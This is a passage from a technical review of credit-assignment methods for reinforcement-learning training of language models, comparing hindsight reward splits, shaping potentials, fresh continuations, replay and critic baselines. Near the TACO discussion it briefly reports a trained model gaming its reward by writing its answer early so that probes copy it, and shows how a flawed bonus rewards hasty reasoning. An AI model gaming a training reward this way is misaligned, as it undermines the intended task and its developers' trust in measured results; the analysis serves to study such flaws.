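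Two of the remedies use hindsight. One of Gao and colleagues' methods, Delta, rewards each step with its own rating minus the next step's rating, and drops the last step's rating. When these rewards are added up, the ratings cancel except for the first step's, so the total is that rating plus the reward for a correct answer. This stops padding, and together with a cap on the ratings it raised accuracy to 31.4%. But the reward-to-go from any step between the first and the last still includes that step's own rating. Suppose the second step can be C, which has a rating of 0.5 and leads to a correct answer 90% of the time, or D, which has a rating of 0.9 and leads to one 85% of the time. Gao and colleagues count a correct answer as 5, so the average reward-to-go is 5.0 for C and 5.15 for D. Training favours D, although the average total is 0.25 higher with C.

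Cheng and colleagues' method gives nearly all of a response's reward to its worst step, which is known only once the response is complete. Suppose the first step is rated 0.3 and the second is rated either 0.8 or 0.2. At their settings, the total reward is about 0.30 if the second step is rated 0.8 and 0.23 if it is rated 0.2. But the second step's own reward is about 0.005 in the first case and 0.15 in the second. Reward-to-go at the second step is just that step's own reward, so it favours the worse step. Their process reward model can give incorrect steps negative ratings, and the update then favours the better step, which may help to explain the method's good results.

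### A test that would decide the question

A small artificial task could remove most of the uncertainty. If the vocabulary has four tokens and every response is five tokens long, each prompt has 1,024 possible responses. A program can list them all, score each one and calculate the expected update exactly, so sampling noise and random seeds don't affect the result.

Researchers could train three copies of the model, one on the full score, one on a prefix-based split such as RUDDER's, and one on a hindsight split, with each response's rewards adding up to the same total in all three. With reward-to-go used for both splits, the prefix-based split has the same expected update as the full score, so the first two copies should follow the same path. If the hindsight copy settles at a lower score and also moves away from the best policy when started there, the hindsight split has shifted the end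 point. The researchers could then switch that copy to the full score and check whether it recovers.

A KL penalty makes the recovery easier to observe. In the two-token example with a penalty, training with the hindsight split settles at a 26.1% probability of C and an expected score of 0.85. After the switch, the probability of C should rise to 59.9% and the score to 0.92. Without the penalty, C can become so rare that recovery takes an extremely long time. When C has a probability of one in a million, the update to its logit is about 250,000 times smaller than at 50%.

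Once the exact version works, the researchers could add sampling, shared network parameters, clipping and a critic one at a time, running many seeds for each. They would then know which of these strengthen or hide the effect before moving to a full-sized language model.

It is unclear whether anyone has run this complete test. Khandoga, Han, He, Barnes, Gao, Cheng and their colleagues did not. Behboudian and colleagues came close with their 2-by-2 grid, where correcting the method restored the optimal policy, but they tested advice about actions rather than ways of splitting a score.

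## How can information from finished responses be used without moving the optimum?

Averaging each token's share over the possible futures doesn't repair a hindsight split. In the two-token counterexample, where C scores 1 and D scores 0.8, the first token would receive 0.44 in both cases if the model writes C and D equally often. The second token would still receive 0.20 for C and 0.72 for D, so training would still end with D.

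Subtracting the average full return works. The average score from the first token onward is 0.9, so C gets a credit of +0.1 and D gets −0.1. The 0.44 is also usable if the second token receives the rest of the score, 0.56 for C and 0.36 for D. In both cases, the trainer subtracts the same number from the score whichever token comes next. The ways to get such a number differ in the resources they require and in how easily a later training step can spoil them.

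### Potentials that use only the prefix

A potential can come from a network trained on finished responses, as in RUDDER and RED, as long as the network scores one prefix at a time and the potential of the finished response is zero. Two methods from 2026 instead interrupt the model partway through a response and ask for its answer so far.

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, published in October, train a model to reach workable plans in conversation. In one of their scenarios, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch, and only Maya knows whether she can attend. Each scenario has two versions, or worlds, that differ in one private fact, and no plan works in both. After each turn, their method, PaCPO, asks the model what plan it would record if the conversation ended there. This tentative plan never enters the conversation.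 A program checks the plans formed in both worlds and computes the potential

$$\Phi_t=0.25\,M_{\text{own}}+0.10\,g_t\,(M_{\text{own}}-M_{\text{other}}).$$

Here $M_{\text{own}}$ is 1 if the plan formed in this world works in this world, and $M_{\text{other}}$ is 1 if the plan formed in the other world would also work here. The gate $g_t$ is 0 before the private fact is available in both conversations and 1 afterward. The potential is zero at the start and end. If it goes from 0 to 0.25, then to 0.35 and back to 0 over three turns, and the conversation scores 1, the turns receive 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65.

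This is ordinary shaping as long as each potential depends only on the conversation so far. The conversation in the other world is a separate sample, so using it does no harm. The gate can violate this condition when the fact comes from the partner, because a language model finds the turn that disclosed it by examining the recorded dialogue. Suppose Maya hints at a conflict in turn 3, and Leo's next question leads her to confirm it in turn 5. The annotating model may then date the disclosure to turn 3, so the potential at turn 3 would depend on Leo's later question. The paired term is worth at most 0.1, so with full reward-to-go this leak could reverse a choice between two replies only if their expected scores differ by less than 0.1. Giving the annotator one prefix at a time would close the leak but require more requests.

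The shaping theorem covers PaCPO's reward but not its complete update, which also depends on its PPO settings. With $\lambda=0.95$ per token, a reward 100 tokens away directly contributes 0.6% of its value to a token's credit, and the rest has to come from the critic. The trainer also averages the update over the $T$ tokens of each dialogue, which is the familiar $1/T$ weighting.

After training with PaCPO, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached a valid plan supported by the conversation in 28.3% of 240 test tasks, compared with 20.4% before training, 25.0% after PPO and 26.3% after GRPO. PaCPO succeeded on only eight more tasks than PPO, and each method had one training run, so the evidence that the shaping helped is weak. With its probes, PaCPO generated only 12.5% more text than PPO, not counting the annotations.

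### What group normalisation breaks

*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) applies a similar idea to models that answer questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. The model gives a quick answer just before the tool call and another after it has reasoned about the result. A correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, and the difference $\Delta$ between the two scores is the value of the call. TACO standardises $\Delta$ within the group of responses to the same question and multiplies it by 0.15. It then adds the result to the credit of every token in the response, unless $\Delta$ is negative.

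TACO's appendix presents $\Delta$ as a difference of potentials and cites the shaping theorem. Feng and colleagues treat this as "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee", because the method normalises within groups and works on whole responses. The missing terminal condition is another reason for this caution. Shaping would also reward the change in potential before the call and subtract the remaining potential at the end. TACO keeps only the change across the call, so a response earns a bonus for being wrong before the call and right after it.

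Suppose a model always calls the tool, but can reason carefully or hastily beforehand. Careful reasoning finds the right answer before the call and keeps it afterward. Hasty reasoning always gives a wrong answer before the call, which the tool then corrects 98% of the time. The average $\Delta$ is 1.96 for hasty reasoning and 0 for careful reasoning. If groups are large and clipping is ignored, hasty reasoning gets more credit at every mixture of the two. Training therefore ends with the model reasoning hastily and answering correctly 98% of the time, although careful reasoning would have achieved 100%.

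Adding the missing terms would not be enough. Shaping is harmless when the trainer later subtracts exactly what it added earlier, but TACO's normalisation divides the score and $\Delta$ by different standard deviations, so the two no longer share a scale and their relative weight changes from group to group. For example, if the tool corrected hasty answers only 90% of the time, a model that began by reasoning hastily in more than about 91% of its responses would stay hasty, while one that began below that level would learn to be careful.

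Subtracting the group's average causes a second problem, because a call that changes nothing has a $\Delta$ of zero but doesn't keep a credit of zero. If one call in a group of eight spoils a correct answer and the other seven change nothing, each of the seven gets a standardised value of +0.38. Normalising the total credit with a single mean and standard deviation for the group would avoid both problems.

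TACO also withholds the final answer's advantage from parts of the response, depending on how the tool call turned out. Feng and colleagues prove that this masking never reverses the sign of a token's contribution. But it gives tokens weights of 0 or 1 that depend on later events, and preserving every sign does not guarantee that training ends at the right policy.

The first probe's answer, given before the tool call, depends only on the prefix at that point, so its score is a valid baseline for the tokens that follow. Those tokens would receive the final score minus the early answer's score, and the tokens before the call would receive the final score.

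TACO's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.1% on twelve benchmarks, against 63.7% for the best comparable agent. When the researchers rewarded the sum of the two probe scores instead of their difference, the average on five benchmarks fell from 72.0% to 67.5%. During training, this variant's accuracy rose fastest at first but ended below plain GRPO's. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to write its answer early so that the probes would copy it. Using the difference removes that incentive, though it doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

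### Fresh continuations from the same prefix

Another option is to measure a prefix's value directly. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, return to the prefix, let the model finish the response $K$ times, and average the scores:

$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\eta_k),$$

where $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_K$ are the new continuations. The credit for a reasoning step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. If three of nine continuations succeed from before a step and eight of nine succeed from after it, every token in the step gets a credit of 5/9, or about 0.56.

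The estimate uses complete responses other than the one the trainer is crediting. Given the prefix, the new continuations are independent of the token that the model originally wrote, so they meet the independence condition for hindsight baselines. The expected policy gradient is therefore correct for any $K$, even $K=1$, though a small $K$ adds noise. Giving one credit to a whole step also keeps the expected gradient correct, provided that the text up to each boundary is enough to identify that boundary. Choosing boundaries after looking at the finished response could reintroduce hindsight information.

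The continuations have to come from the current policy, and generating them takes a lot of compute. For a solution of ten equal steps, nine continuations from the start of each step contain about 50 times as much text as the solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems with $K=9$ continuations per step and compared the compute used with PPO's.

| | 1.1-billion-parameter RhoMath | 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath |
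|---|---|---|
| Time per iteration | up to 5 times PPO's | up to 2 times PPO's |
| Steps to reach PPO's best accuracy | 9 times fewer | 2.8 times fewer |
| Total time to reach it | 3.0 times less | 1.51 times less |

VinePPO was faster overall because each update was better. PPO's critic was poor at comparing steps. For most of training, it picked the best of five next steps sampled from the same prefix about as often as chance. Yet its predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, which would normally suggest a well-trained critic. VinePPO also avoids storing a critic, which takes 112 gigabytes of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model.

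These savings may not hold for very long responses. For an agent that works through 64 rounds of tool use, sampling nine continuations from every round would require 576 partial runs for each run used in training.

### Replaying a decision against an alternative

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, June 2026) saves computation by replaying only some decisions. Its method, PCCC-RL, trains agents that answer questions by searching for passages, reading them and checking claims. At a selected decision, it restores the state of the tools and runs the task to the end twice, once with the agent's action and once with an alternative. The same frozen policy finishes both runs. The difference in final score, $D_t$, is a noisy measurement of how much better the action was than the alternatives.

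A predictor supplies a provisional credit $d_t$ for every action. PCCC-RL replays the action with a known probability $q_t$ and corrects the prediction:

$$\hat\Delta_t=d_t+\frac{S_t}{q_t}\,(D_t-d_t),$$

where $S_t$ is 1 if the replay takes place and 0 otherwise. Suppose the prediction is 0.2, a replay would show a difference of 1, and the probability of a replay is 25%. The credit is then 3.4 a quarter of the time and 0.2 otherwise, which averages exactly 1. A poor predictor therefore adds noise but no bias. It must not learn from the current batch's replays before the trainer has computed the credits, and the recorded probabilities must be the ones actually used.

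Theorem 2 of the paper states that these credits give the correct gradient on average for the policy that collected the data,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t g_t\,\hat\Delta_t\Big]=\nabla J,$$

where $g_t$ is again the direction that makes the action more likely. The condition is that the alternative comes from a distribution that depends only on the prefix. Its expected score $B(s_t)$ is then an ordinary baseline. If the choice of alternative also depends on the agent's action $a_t$, the expected update gains an extra term, $-\mathbb{E}[\sum_t g_t B(s_t,a_t)]$, which generally is not zero.

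Comparing each action with its closest variant breaks this condition because it subtracts different numbers from different actions' scores. Suppose search query C leads to an expected score of 1 and a slight rewording of it to 0.95, while query D leads to 0.8 and a slight rewording of it to 0.3. C then gets a credit of 0.05 and D gets 0.5. Both comparisons are accurate, but training ends with D, the query with the lower expected score. Meng and colleagues give a more extreme case in which the reference for each action is the action's own score, so every credit is zero and the agent learns nothing.

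They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and counted an answer as correct only if it also cited exactly the right supporting evidence. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over eight training runs, on three sets of questions that require combining several passages. The access-matched method performed the same number of replays but trained on a score fitted to the results, without the correction for replay probability. C3 is an earlier method that also runs alternative continuations.

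| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3 | 29.5 | 48.1 |
| Access-matched replay | 52.5 | 33.0 | 50.4 |
| C3 | 55.8 | 35.9 | 52.4 |
| PCCC-RL | 56.7 | 36.8 | 52.2 |

PCCC-RL beat access-matched replay by 4.2 points on HotpotQA and 3.9 on MuSiQue, which supports the correction. A stricter test, comparing one corrected update with one uncorrected update from the same checkpoint and replay records, was inconclusive. The corrected update scored 0.12 points higher on HotpotQA and 0.36 higher on MuSiQue, but both confidence intervals included zero.

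All methods in the table had the same limit on generated text, including replays. Under this limit, PCCC-RL used about 14% more computation than ordinary training. For the same number of original runs, it needed about twice as much as ordinary training. On MuSiQue, C3 and a version that replayed decisions uniformly at random did better than PCCC-RL at the largest amount of computation tested. PCCC-RL also requires restoring the tools to exactly their earlier state, which is feasible for a local search index but not for an agent that has sent an email or bought something on a live website.

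### Reference information in the baseline

Self-distillation uses a known solution to judge which tokens look right, and this can move the optimum. *VASPO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) also uses a known solution, but gives it to PPO's critic. The critic predicts how likely the model, which doesn't see the solution, is to succeed from each prefix. With $\gamma=\lambda=1$, a token's credit is the final score minus this prediction. Suppose a response states that 17 × 24 is 398. A critic that has the correct product can lower its prediction immediately, so the sound steps that follow get less of the blame for the wrong final answer.

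The dataset's solution exists before the model writes anything, and the critic's input excludes the current token and everything after it. The critic's prediction is therefore a valid baseline even when it is inaccurate, so this part of VASPO doesn't change the expected gradient. Two other steps make the full estimator biased.

VASPO updates its critic on the responses' scores before computing their credits, so the critic's predictions can include hindsight. If the update moved every prediction the same fraction of the way towards its response's score, all the credits would shrink by the same factor, which is harmless. If the critic fits some responses more closely than others, the update in effect weights tokens using scores known only after the responses are finished. One pass over a large batch probably causes little bias, and skipping the update lowered average accuracy on four mathematics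 benchmarks from 56.3% to 55.0%. A trainer could keep most of the benefit by crediting each half of the responses with a critic fitted to the other half, but this requires two critics.

The second step of VASPO is more serious. It multiplies positive credits by a weight between 0.8 and 1.2, depending on how much reading the solution raises the token's probability, and leaves negative credits unchanged. Suppose approach C succeeds 60% of the time and approach D 55%, and reading the solution triples the model's odds of choosing D over C. Even with an exact critic, a model that starts out using both equally often ends up always choosing D, because D's successes get more weight than C's.

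VASPO averaged 53.2% on six mathematics benchmarks with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 50.6% for PPO. An ablation separates the effects of the two uses of the solution.

| | Four mathematics benchmarks | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 53.5 | 59.2 |
| Solution given to the critic only | 55.7 | 59.7 |
| Solution also used for token weights | 56.3 | 60.8 |

On mathematics, about four fifths of the gain came from the critic, which is unbiased apart from the early update. On logic puzzles, most of the gain came from the token weights. Wu and colleagues also found that the solution improved the critic's predictions late in a response but made them worse near the beginning. The method needs worked solutions, and the mathematics average fell to 54.6% when only final answers were available. It also makes the critic's inputs longer and adds a pass over each response to compute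 the token weights.

### Fading out the split, or crediting the full return

A trainer who wants to keep a hindsight split can reduce its weight to zero during training. RLSD and CEPO do this with their token weights. Once the weight is zero, the updates are the same as in ordinary training, so the possible end points are too. However, the model may no longer be able to reach the better end point.

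In the two-token case, C gets more credit than D only when the split's weight is below about 0.28. Suppose that weight falls steadily from 1 to 0 over $N$ small updates, and the remaining weight goes to the full score. C's credit is then 0.16 lower than D's on average during the fade, and 0.2 higher afterwards. If training follows the expected update exactly, the model needs another $0.8N$ updates after the fade to return C to its starting probability. RLSD's schedule, with 50 steps of fading and 150 afterwards, would leave ample time for this, but CEPO's, with 25 and 25, would leave barely enough. With sampled responses, a long fade can also make C so rare that it never appears in a group.

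Fading therefore takes the least effort but gives the weakest guarantee. It makes sense when the split is informative early on and training can continue until the original score levels off. CEPO, for example, did better with fading than with constant weights.

Crediting every token with the full return avoids moving the optimum but discards the split of the return across tokens. The trainer can then reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline computed from the prefix, such as the one VinePPO or VASPO's critic provides.

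The table shows what each remedy does to the second token's credit in the two-token case, starting from equal probabilities.

| Credit for the second token | C | D | Training ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight split with reward-to-go | 0.20 | 0.72 | D |
| The same, with each share averaged over possible futures | 0.20 | 0.72 | D |
| Prefix potential of 0.44, zero at the end | 0.56 | 0.36 | C |
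| Fresh continuations, on average | 0.10 | −0.10 | C |
| Replay against C or D, drawn with equal probability | 0.10 | −0.10 | C |
| Full return minus an exact critic's prediction | 0.10 | −0.10 | C |
| Full return | 1.00 | 0.80 | C |
| Hindsight split, faded out | 0.20, rising to 1.00 | 0.72, rising to 0.80 | C, if enough training remains |

Except for fading, every remedy that works puts C ahead by exactly 0.2, the true difference between the scores. An inaccurate potential or critic would change both credits by the same amount, so C would still lead by 0.2.

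### How to check a claim that the optimum is unchanged

1. Identify what the claim covers: the policies that maximise return, the KL-regularised optimum, or the policy that training reaches.
2. Add up the changes to the reward over a whole response, including the potential of the completion and any discounting. The total must be the same for every completion of a prompt.
3. Find out whether a token's credit is the full return, the reward-to-go or only the token's own share. Anything the credit leaves out or subtracts must have the same average whichever token comes next.
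4. Trace every input to the credit. Segment boundaries, annotations, response length and a critic fitted to the same response can all carry hindsight.
5. Look at what happens to the credit after the proof ends. Separate normalisation, masks and weights that apply only to successes can all undo the guarantee.
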